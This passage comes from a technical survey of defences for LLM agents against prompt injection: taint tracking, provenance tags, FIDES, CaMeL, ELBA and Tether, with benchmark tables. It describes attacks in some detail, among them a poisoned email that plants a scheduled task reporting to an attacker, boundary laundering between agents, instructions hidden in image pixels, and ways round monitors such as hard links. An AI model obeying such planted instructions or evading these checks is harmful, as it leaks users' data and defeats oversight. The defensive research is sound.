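I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For very small changes to a span's vectors, the score does not understate the information that reaches the next token, apart from an error that becomes negligible as the changes shrink. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly near the prompt. A proof-checking program, Lean 4, has verified the mathematics, but not that any actual model meets the assumption.

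The theorem doesn't limit what happens when an attacker replaces the span with different words, because the vectors of two words are usually far apart. It applies to one fixed prompt and gives no numerical limit on the error for noise of a particular size. It also doesn't cover scores borrowed from a smaller model or the reviewer's decision. The working system estimates the score by random sampling, which adds some uncertainty. Under the published bound, getting within 50% of the correct value with 95% confidence takes 38 samples, each of which requires running the model forwards and backwards.

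F measures only local influence. When the model is choosing between two tokens, F is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This product is 0.25 when the odds are even and about 0.001 when the model is 99.9% certain. An injection that makes the model nearly certain can therefore score near zero, even though deleting it would reverse the answer. The theorem still holds, because a tiny change to the injection would make almost no difference. Certainty also lowers the scores of the other spans at that point, so ranking the spans should be more reliable than comparing each one with a fixed threshold.

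### Graded labels

Scores like these could support a proposal in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* to replace all-or-nothing labels with graded ones. Each output would carry a value for each labelled input, measuring how much information the output contains about that input. The planner's answer about prices might have a high value for the price list and values near zero for the email and the customer list, so the mail tool would let it through.

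The mail tool would need a threshold, and a safe one is hard to choose because the harm depends little on the amount of information. A decision to approve or refuse a payment is one bit, as is the fact that a certain person is on the customer list. An attacker could also spread stolen data over many messages that each stay below the threshold. A graded label is therefore better suited to deciding which outputs a person should review than to deciding which payments to make.

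*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests two other research directions for separating the influence of different inputs. One is to remove or alter an input and observe how the agent's actions change, much as Siddiqui and colleagues do with documents. The other is to interpret the model's internal workings well enough to replace them with an understandable algorithm, to which ordinary label rules could apply.

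### Tracing influence through a whole run

Permissive propagation and GIF examine one model output at a time, but the outsider's paragraph may pass through several outputs and a memory file before it does harm. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches the log of a completed run for connections between untrusted sources and sensitive tool calls.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of the run's tool calls, with links that record where data came from. When an agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the text's taint labels with it and restores them when an agent retrieves the text, even if that happens days later in another session. For each sensitive call, it then checks whether text from a linked source appears in the call's arguments, starting with the cheapest comparison:

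- a random identifier that NeuroTaint had added to the source;
- shared sequences of characters;
- similarity of meaning, which can catch a paraphrase;
- similarity of meaning with separate chunks of the source, so that one hostile paragraph does not get lost in a long page.

Even if nothing matches, the source may have influenced the decision. In one test case, a poisoned search result contains a sentence requiring the agent to send all its findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent switches from its usual tool to one that sends the data out, but that sentence appears nowhere in the call. NeuroTaint uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call if the result had been neutral. Siddiqui's method runs the model again, but NeuroTaint relies on the prediction and does not correct any errors in it.

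Cai and colleagues found no benchmark that labelled this kind of propagation, so they built TaintBench, which has 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the 400 scenarios, untrusted content reaches or influences the sensitive call. They ran the agents on GPT-4.1 mini and compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, which checks information-flow labels before tool calls.

| Result on TaintBench | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
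|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were correct | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Real flows found | 93.5% | 54.0% |
| F1 score, which combines the two rates above | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| Flows found after several steps of paraphrase | 35 of 42 | 31 of 42 |
| Influence on decisions found | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Flows found across sessions or agents | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| False alarms when source and output only shared a topic | 14 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

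The comparison favours NeuroTaint in several ways. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is built to detect, although they fixed the correct answers before testing either system. FIDES raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This could be due more to a poor fit with those frameworks than to a general weakness of label tracking. Many of its 106 false alarms are label creep, since a system that follows the join rule should raise an alarm whenever untrusted data could have influenced a sensitive call. The two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions.

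NeuroTaint's weak point is the last row, where it raised a false alarm in every case. A summary of public information will resemble an untrusted web page on the same subject, even if the agent never used that page. Only 14 of the 200 harmless scenarios tested this, but such overlap is probably much more common in office work, so NeuroTaint would likely raise more false alarms there. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the flagged runs, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also 8 of the 187 real flows.

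NeuroTaint works after the run has finished, so it doesn't slow the agent, but it also doesn't block anything. It adds about a quarter of a second per run. In the example, it could identify the outsider's email as the cause of the theft and show which memory notes to delete, but only after the customer list had left the company.

### Tags that rewording cannot remove

Maloyan and Namiot (2026) don't estimate influence at all in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*. They study attacks in which hostile text enters through one route, stays in the agent's memory, files or scheduled tasks, and takes effect later through another.

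The main example begins with an email that recommends a daily "health check" and includes the attacker's web address. The agent saves a note about it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email, and the agent creates a scheduled task that reports to the attacker's address. The software treats the task as the owner's request. In a small test, a model created the task with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials, despite a security warning around the note.

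In their design, every item has source tags that record the channel, person and device it came from. An item *f* that the agent makes from earlier items b₁ to bₙ inherits all of their tags:

Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ)).

Here τ(b) is the set of tags that an item received on arrival, and Π(b) is the set it has accumulated. This is the join rule applied to sets of sources instead of levels such as "untrusted". The sets can only grow, and the owner can use them to identify which source caused a problem.

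The rule covers memory notes, files, add-on skills and summaries of old conversations. It also covers the text of the tool call, which inherits the tags of everything that has been in the context since the session began. An attacker therefore can't remove the tags by getting the model to reword the email, translate it or copy only the web address. Unlike NeuroTaint, this scaffold doesn't need to recognise a paraphrase, because it never compares the wording. An item without a known origin counts as untrusted.

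In the health-check example, the tags on the scheduled task include the owner and the sender of the email. The scaffold refuses the task because the sender isn't on the owner's trusted list. The owner can still approve that exact action once, through a channel the model cannot write to.

The design allows full label creep. Once a single email from a stranger enters a session, every later action in that session with lasting or outside effects needs the owner's approval. In the example company, that would include the answer about prices.

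Maloyan and Namiot specify the defence and prove that every action the scaffold allows either has only trusted tags or has a fresh approval from the owner. The proof depends on seven assumptions, including that every read and write passes through the checks, that the tags are correct on arrival, and that nobody can forge an approval. Their code passes 42 tests, but the part that connects it to OpenClaw's scheduling path covers only five of the ten points where the design requires a hook. They did not measure attack success rates or the effect on ordinary work. They planned to do so in a later study with at least 200 runs per condition and 50 harmless tasks.

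## Enforcing labels in code at tool calls and outgoing messages

A scaffold can enforce labels by letting the model propose any action and having ordinary code check the labels before the action runs. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an injection attack or a model error can make an agent do anything it could do at a user's request. The code therefore checks the proposed action and the labels on its data, regardless of why the model proposed it.

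In the three-agent company, the sender's mail tool is the obvious sink. The messages between the agents are also sinks, because an infection cannot spread without them. The notes that an agent saves and later reloads are sinks too.

### Labels on messages, calls and results in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's design for the loop in which a scaffold queries a model and runs the model's tool calls. FIDES attaches a label to every message, tool call, argument and result.

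1. The developer's instructions and the user's request enter the context as trusted and public.
2. When a tool returns data, code wrapped around the tool adds labels. It can label each field separately, so an email's body can have a different label from its date.
3. The model reads the context and proposes a tool call, which gets its label by the join rule.
4. Ordinary code compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the policy for that tool. If they violate the policy, the tool does not run, and the agent receives a notice of the refusal and can try something else.
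5. If the tool runs, its result gets the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data that the tool read.

A confidentiality label in FIDES can be a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first covers actions with consequences, such as a payment, and allows a call only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The second covers tools that send information out, and allows a call only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that information. The second policy limits the damage an injection can do, but doesn't stop the injection from steering the agent. In the example company, the outsider is not a permitted reader of the customer list, so the policy would block the mail tool from sending it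 there.

On its own, the first policy would cause label creep by stopping an agent from doing anything consequential after it had read one stranger's email. FIDES reduces this by keeping untrusted text out of the context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context's, the scaffold stores that data in a variable and shows the model the variable's name in its place. The rest of the result stays visible. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and just before the call runs, the scaffold replaces the name with the real content, which keeps its own label.

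A call can therefore be trusted even if one of its arguments is not. For example, a developer can require the model to choose a message's recipient from trusted data but let the body contain web search results.

Some tasks need a model to read the hidden text. FIDES uses a quarantined model with no tools for this and stores its answer in another untrusted variable. The main model can then send a colleague a summary of three emails without seeing any of them. If the main model has to see a variable's contents to decide what to do next, it can open the variable, and the main model's context then takes on the variable's label.

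### Security and task completion with FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. In the attacks, planted text contained instructions to call particular tools. The table gives the number of successful attacks on agents that used GPT-4o. "Variables only" means FIDES without the quarantined model or the ability to open variables. The tool filter is an earlier defence in which the model, before starting a task, discards the tools it doesn't need.

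| Agent | Successful attacks, no policy checks | Successful attacks, policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 |
| Tool filter | 20 | Not tested |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column come from a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring counted 20 successful attacks against the ordinary agent with policy checks, 14 against the agent with variables only, and 3 against FIDES. Costa and colleagues rejected all of these because the policy had blocked the tool, the policy had allowed a harmless action by design, or the attack had changed only the wording of the agent's answer.

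AgentDojo doesn't supply labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore covered every route of attack from the start, an advantage a company would lack. The experiment is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often developers would get them right.

Task completion depended heavily on the environment. These are the percentages of ordinary tasks that agents using OpenAI's o1 model completed without an attack.

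| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged equally over the four environments, the ordinary agent's completion rate falls from 84% to 44% with the checks and recovers to 61% with FIDES. The remaining loss, which Costa and colleagues call modest, is more than a quarter of the tasks that the unprotected agent could do. With the weaker GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 50%, partly because that model mixed up variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. Better models should make fewer such errors, but they can't help with the many banking tasks in which the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, because the policy is meant to block those.

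### CaMeL and the dual-model pattern

The quarantined model comes from a pattern that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model with no tools processes untrusted text, which never reaches the privileged model that has the tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions presented in 2025, applies the pattern more strictly than FIDES.

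CaMeL's privileged model reads only the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. A separate interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and passes untrusted text to the quarantined model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. If an employee asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, the program contains no call to the tool that sends mail, and the outsider's paragraph can't add one.

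The fixed program doesn't protect the values that pass through it, so an attacker could still get the quarantined model to extract a false address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy function that checks the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

The protection depends on which parts of a message the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, gives an example in which the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email that contains a prompt injection. The policy requires the subject and body to be trusted, so the injection cannot change them. But it does not check the recipient, so a false address in the email would presumably redirect the message.

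*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo tests with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it as much more secure than spotlighting, sandwiching or tool filters, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. In tests with 2026 models on the Slack tasks, the drop was much larger.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

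CaMeL's protection for a single agent does not automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2 and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent and the database agent ran the same programs as they would have without the attack. But the coordinating agent put the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to an outside address.

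Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The outsider's paragraph takes the same route from the reader to the planner. They ran the agents without data policies to test control-flow integrity alone. A rule at the mail tool limiting who may read the data might have stopped the theft, but only if the tags had passed from one agent to the next.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions written by the parent's privileged model, and the other carries values derived from untrusted data, with their tags. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five underlying models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small gap between the last two rates probably understates the danger of using separate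 CaMeLs, because the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the boundary between agents, as the attack on the job applicants' data was written to do. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer ordinary tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing restricted Python with a purpose-built language, because restricted Python inherits features, such as exceptions and code that inspects itself, that make strong guarantees difficult. CaMeLoT extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, to verify plans before they run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer.

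### Subagents that keep their tools

A program written before any data arrives can't respond to anything unexpected in it. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, remove this restriction by checking every program an agent writes, including those it writes after reading untrusted text.

The ELBA system requires agents to write in Haskell, a programming language whose types record the effects that code may have, such as writing a file or sending a message. The developer specifies the type that an agent's program must have. A type checker rejects any program that doesn't fit, and the model gets the error and tries again. An accepted program can read some data and then start a subagent, which writes the next program. The parent can give a subagent narrower permissions than its own but never wider ones.

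Zhou and colleagues reused LIO, an established Haskell library for information flow. Each computation has a current label, which becomes more restrictive with everything it reads, and tools check this label when called. A parent agent can run a subagent in isolation and receive its result as a sealed value, so the parent's label doesn't change. The subagent keeps its tools after reading untrusted text, but they accept only the calls that its new label allows. In the example company, the reader could open the email and then search the public price list, which CaMeL's quarantined model could not do. The mail tool would still refuse the reader's calls.

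Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The table gives the number completed without an attack.

| Model | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies off | ELBA, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 14 |

With so few tasks, the difference for any one model could be due to chance, but ELBA also led by a wide margin across 105 combinations of task and planted attack. The Slack tasks probably favour ELBA. Costa and colleagues found that in 43% of them the agent has to see data before it can choose its next step, compared with 5% of the office tasks. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it queried the model more often.

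All four models resisted every planted attack even with the policies off, so these attacks could not show what the policies add. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated complete capture by replacing a subagent's entire prompt with the data it received whenever that data contained an injection, so that its only task was the attacker's. Out of 735 attempts per model, between 114 and 310 succeeded with the policies off, and none succeeded with them on. This is a more useful test of a scaffold than an ordinary attack success rate, because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack text is. With the policies on, the models completed 40% to 48% of their tasks, down from 67% to 76%.

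### Labels on files and shell commands

FIDES, CaMeL and ELBA rely on the developer knowing what each tool does. A coding agent with a command line is harder to check, because one command can start a script that reads any file and contacts any server. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks what a command does when it runs.

Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds its network traffic at a local proxy. It uses this record to infer a series of simple actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and compares them with the policy. It makes the file changes permanent and forwards the traffic only if the policy allows every action.

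In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential list of servers over the report, and uploads the report again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, identical command because the copy gave the report file the server list's label. The copy doesn't change the label of the agent's context, since the list's contents never entered it. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as data moving between them, which can cause false alarms.

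Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy's 24 rules in Lean 4, the language Štorek and colleagues used to check their proof, and proved that seven properties of the policy hold for action sequences of any length. One is that an agent that has seen untrusted data cannot change protected files, except caches. A rule like this would probably have stopped AgentWorm if the protected files had included the agent's configuration.

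The evaluation compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews each action, by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
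| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

The table covers only runs in which Tether can trace every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22% of the LinuxArena runs would need a person or another model to judge the content, for example when an agent writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit. Tether also can't trace background processes or database queries in detail, though it can block them altogether. Sistla and colleagues used benchmark runs to refine the policy, so it may block more harmless work elsewhere.

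The proofs cover the policy but not the code that turns system requests into actions. An attacking model told it had to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, partly because Tether did not track hard links (additional names for the same file). After fixes over three versions, the success rate fell to zero.

### Endorsement, declassification and short answers

Endorsement raises the trust level of data, and declassification lowers its secrecy level. They let the company answer its mail despite its strict labels. Each needs a reason that an attacker can't supply.

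A person's approval can justify an exception to a label policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and tells the model the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. When the model needs a hidden variable, it can ask the user to endorse the contents before opening it, or open it without endorsement and ask the user to approve a later call. Once one unendorsed variable has entered the context, hiding the others no longer helps. For secret data, Prudentia asks the user to approve individual calls, because whether a disclosure is appropriate usually depends on the situation.

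FIDES has another method, which doesn't require a person. The software that runs the quarantined model lets it answer only with a permitted value, such as "yes" or "no", so an attacker who controls the model can't express much through it. If there are *k* permitted values, each answer carries at most log₂ *k* bits of the attacker's choice, and *m* answers carry at most *m* × log₂ *k* bits.

In the example company, the quarantined reader could answer three questions about each email.

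| Question | Permitted answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| What is the email about? | Invoice, order, complaint, other | 2 bits |
| Which open invoice does it concern? | One of 1,000 numbers, or none | 10 bits |
| Does the writer want a reply? | Yes, no | 1 bit |

The outsider can choose among 4 × 1,001 × 2 = 8,008 combinations of answers, or about 13 bits, and the developer fixed all of them in advance. A made-up address of 20 letters takes 20 × log₂ 26, or about 94 bits, so even the address to which the customer list should go does not fit. An infectious prompt is much longer still, because it has to carry its whole text. But a free-text summary of 300 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to 300 × log₂ 100,000, or about 5,000 bits, which is enough to hold the outsider's paragraph word for word.

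If every outgoing message is a sink, the invoice question goes through the company as follows.

| Message | Contents | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reader to planner | Three answers | The scaffold confirms that each answer is on its list, then endorses it. |
| Planner to sender | The status of one invoice and the customer's address, both from company records | The contents must be trusted, and the sender must be a permitted reader. |
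| Sender to the outside | A reply with the status | The recipient must be a permitted reader of the invoice, which means staff or that customer. |
| Reader to the employee's screen | A free-text summary of the email | The scaffold may show it to a person as outside text, but may not put it in another agent's context. |

The mail tool sends the reply, and the hidden paragraph reaches only the employee's screen. If the planner had also loaded the whole customer list, which only staff may read, the same restriction would apply to the reply, and the mail tool would refuse to send it. The scaffold therefore has to give the planner only the one invoice or keep the list in a hidden variable. If the company labels all its records simply as secret, it needs a declassification rule instead, one that lets an invoice's status go to the address on that invoice.

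The number of possible combinations limits what an attacker can express but not the harm they can do, since a single bit can be enough to approve a payment. Endorsement is reasonable here because the worst any of the 8,008 combinations can cause is an unnecessary email to a real customer.

Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the version of FIDES they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. They also tested a looser form of the first policy, which checked the label of a call but not the labels of its arguments. Under that rule, an agent can forward a stranger's email to a colleague as a hidden variable, and the colleague's agent may then read the email and obey any instructions in it. An infection could therefore pass through an agent without capturing it. To prevent this, the scaffold has to check the label of the message body as well, or make sure the next scaffold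 receives that label.

### Remaining attacks and costs

An attacker who cannot add a step can still supply false data for an existing one. The attacker might claim that an invoice was paid, or name another customer's invoice, and the quarantined model would pass this on accurately. Developers can restrict the arguments of tool calls, for example by allowing payments only to accounts already on file. This works when the company has a trusted record to check against.

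Labels on individual fields can also hide this kind of influence. In one banking test, the user asked the agent to change the password if it saw a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, but the agent judged one transaction suspicious by its amount and changed the password. The benchmark's labels treated amounts as trusted, although anyone who makes a payment chooses its amount.

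Harmful text can also reach a person, as in an AgentDojo attack that gets the agent to recommend a particular place to the user. FIDES does not prevent this attack, because it changes neither the sequence of actions nor who receives secret data. Costa and colleagues suggest that the interface could show the user the untrusted label or withhold the text. The label still leaves the user to decide whether to trust the text, and withholding all untrusted text would make an email assistant useless.

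FIDES also allows the kind of flow Denning described in which no data is copied. For example, an agent's choice of tool can reveal something about a secret. Costa and colleagues accept these flows because stopping them would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything secret.

Someone also has to write the policies. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. General rules reduce the work. In the FIDES tests, three policies covered 27 tools, and Tether used the same rules for every task, changing only the labels and the lists of permitted hosts and files. Tether's rules were drafted with the help of a language model and checked for mistakes using proofs. A proof can show that the rules have a stated property, but a person still has to decide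 which properties the company needs.

Label enforcement causes the most serious problems in tasks where untrusted content legitimately determines the next action. The example company, for instance, has to act on requests in its customers' mail. For most routine requests, a developer can let the quarantined model choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. Such a list doesn't help a coding agent that has to follow the installation instructions of an unfamiliar package. ELBA lets the agent continue with reduced permissions, and Prudentia asks the user.

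People who receive too many approval requests start approving them without reading, and the requests then no longer protect them. Suppose one run in a thousand is an attack, and a monitor stops every attack along with 4.7% of harmless runs, which was Tether's overall rate. Users would then see about 47 false alarms for each attack. Fine-grained labels are therefore important for security as well as convenience, because they reduce false alarms.

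### Label checks in released scaffolds

Microsoft has included a version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its software library for building agents, since version 1.3.0. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026), the feature is experimental and developers have to switch it on. It has two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and three confidentiality labels: public, private and user identity. The checks run before a sensitive tool does, according to Microsoft's product documentation. By default, the scaffold hides untrusted results in variables and sends them to a quarantined model. The main model still chooses each step as it goes, unlike in CaMeL, where the program is fixed in advance.

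The worked example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report instructing it to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so labels its context private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the scaffold blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

Microsoft's description is less clear about whether the same agent could spread an infection. In one place, the comment tool refuses to run while any untrusted text is in the context, but the sample code sets only a confidentiality limit on that tool. If that is the only check, the attacker could get the agent to post the hidden instruction where other agents would read it, because the instruction itself is public. To stop infection, a developer has to set an integrity rule on every tool that publishes text, as the sample does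 for the tool that writes files.

Other widely used protections restrict actions without tracking where data came from. Zhou and colleagues describe Claude Code's controls as an operating-system sandbox and rules that match the text of commands or prompt the user. They also mention Agent Origin Sets in Google's Chrome browser, which limit the websites an agent can read or change. These controls can stop the reader from contacting an unknown server, but they can't distinguish an email containing the published price list from one with the customer list.

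Even in Agent Framework, the protection depends on developers labelling each source. The scaffold treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if a developer forgot to label the company's mailbox, it would treat the outsider's paragraph as trusted, just like the employee's request. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead.

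## Carrying labels from one agent to another without tampering

A scaffold that runs several agents can keep labels attached to their messages, because the text and labels stay in its own records. When the reader sends a summary to the planner, the scaffold copies the summary into the planner's context and records that the context now contains untrusted text. If the two agents run in separate scaffolds, perhaps at different companies, the reader's scaffold sends the summary over a network, by default without the label. The label has an effect only if the sending scaffold writes it into the message and the receiving scaffold reads it, has reason to trust it and enforces it.

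An integrity label protects the receiver, but the sender writes it, so a captured sender can mark an outsider's text as trusted. The receiving scaffold should therefore treat incoming text as untrusted unless it has independent evidence that the label is correct. A confidentiality label protects the sender, but only the receiver can enforce it once the data has arrived. The sending scaffold should therefore treat the message itself as a sink and release secret data only to permitted readers.

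### Fields for origin and trust in A2A and MCP

Developers often connect agents with two open protocols: A2A, which Han's attacks used, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to data sources and tools, including other agents wrapped as tools. Neither protocol has a standard field for where content came from or how far to trust it.

Google Cloud's *Message* describes an A2A-style message as having a role, content, a free-form metadata object, a list of extensions, and identifiers for the message, the conversation and the task. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines the role as "user" for the agent making the request and "agent" for the one responding. So when the planner gives the sender a task, the planner's text arrives under the role "user", although no person wrote it.

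The MCP rows in this table describe the July 28, 2026 version, as set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) and *Tools* (2026).

| Field | Who fills it in | What the receiver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| MCP: name and version of the client or server | The sender, with no verification | Nothing. The specification advises against using it for security decisions. |
| MCP: hints about a tool, such as "read-only" | The server that offers the tool | Treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. |
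| MCP: notes on a result's audience, priority and last change | The server | Nothing |
| MCP: extra metadata under a developer's own key | Either side | Nothing |
| A2A: free-form metadata | The sender | Nothing |
| A2A: extensions | The receiving agent's developer declares them, and the client opts in | Follow the extension's own rules, if both sides support it. |

A company could put labels in the MCP metadata or in an A2A extension. MCP clients that don't recognize the company's key would ignore it. According to the documentation of A2A's Go library on pkg.go.dev, A2A extensions can be stricter, because an agent can mark one as required and return an error to clients that don't declare support for it. A client could still declare support and fill in the labels falsely.

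The MCP community is working on a standard field for labels. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog listed five proposals for new annotations, including a draft from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. Under the draft, tool results would carry labels, and a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall, as under the join rule. The July version of the protocol doesn't include the draft.

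When the community reviewed the first tool hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it knows it can't trust. The project left each client to decide how much weight to give the hints. According to the project's blog post, if a proposal depends on an annotation being true, the guarantee belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. A standard label field would help scaffolds from different developers find each other's labels, but the receiver would still need proof of who wrote the label.

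### What the sender's identity proves

Lotfi and Karim (2026) point out in *Securing Agentic AI* that the sender's identity in an A2A request covers only one hop. When an agent passes on a task, the next agent sees its immediate caller but not the person who started the task or the agents in between. The protocol's security controls are also largely optional guidance, so an agent cannot assume that the agent it is communicating with applies them.

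Even for that one hop, the identity has the same limit as the sender's name in LLM Tagging. If the planner passes on the outsider's paragraph, the credential correctly identifies the planner but does not show that the words came from elsewhere. Encrypting the connection or signing the request would not change this.

The rest of the conversation may not come from the identified sender either. According to Lotfi and Karim, A2A's conversation identifiers have no owner, so any authenticated client that obtains a valid one can read the conversation's history or add text that affects later tasks. Agents also describe their own skills in a file called an Agent Card. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* covers how to verify signatures on these cards. A signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but not that the agent has the listed skills.

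The receiver can't check the missing history on its own, because A2A lets agents keep their prompts, tools and plans private. This privacy is useful for companies that don't want to reveal how their agents work, but Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that it makes debugging and assigning liability harder. They expect production systems to need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

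### A trusted layer that writes and checks the labels

One solution is to have software between the agents and their tools write every label, so that no label depends on an agent's own claims. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues built such a system for MCP in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) and call the method decode-time provenance binding.

The scheme is designed to counter an attack that hides an instruction in the logo of an email signature. The instruction can be in the lowest bit of the pixels' colour values, in the frequency components of small blocks of the image, or in the file's metadata. A scanner that reads only the email's text does not detect it. When one of the agent's tools decodes the image, it turns the instruction into text, which the agent may then pass to other agents as ordinary output.

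The layer signs its labels with a keyed-hash message authentication code (HMAC), a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Software with the key can recompute the code to check the message, and without the key it is infeasible to produce a valid code for an altered message. The layer creates this record for each tool result:

ℓ = (p, t, τ, π, δ, σ), with σ = HMACₖ(p ‖ t ‖ τ ‖ π ‖ δ).

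Here *p* is the text the tool returned, *t* is the tool, τ is the label (trusted or untrusted), π describes the origin, and δ lists the records of the inputs. The signature σ covers all of these, joined (‖), and the key *k* never leaves the layer.

The first algorithm runs whenever a tool returns a result.

1. The layer looks up the records of the tool's inputs. It uses its own identifiers and ignores anything the agent claims about the inputs.
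2. It labels the result untrusted if the tool is on a list of decoding tools or if any input was untrusted. Otherwise it labels the result trusted.
3. It signs the record and stores it in a ledger that agents cannot edit.
4. If the result is untrusted, the layer adds it to the taint set of the current context, which lists the untrusted results that have entered that context.
5. It gives the agent a handle, an identifier that refers to the record.

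The second algorithm runs before a tool call. The developer lists the critical tools, such as those that send email, make payments or export secrets.

1. If the tool is not critical, the layer allows the call.
2. The layer looks up the handles in the call's arguments, then the records those depended on, and so on back to the start of the chain.
3. It blocks the call if any of these records is untrusted, has an invalid signature or refers to an input missing from the ledger.
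4. It blocks the call if the context's taint set contains an untrusted result that nobody has explicitly cleared.
5. Otherwise it allows the call.

Suppose the outsider hides the paragraph in a logo, and the reader's image tool decodes it. The layer labels the decoded text untrusted and taints the reader's context. When the reader relays the text, the layer delivers the message and taints the planner's context, then the sender's. The mail tool rejects the sender's call, even if its arguments contain nothing from the logo.

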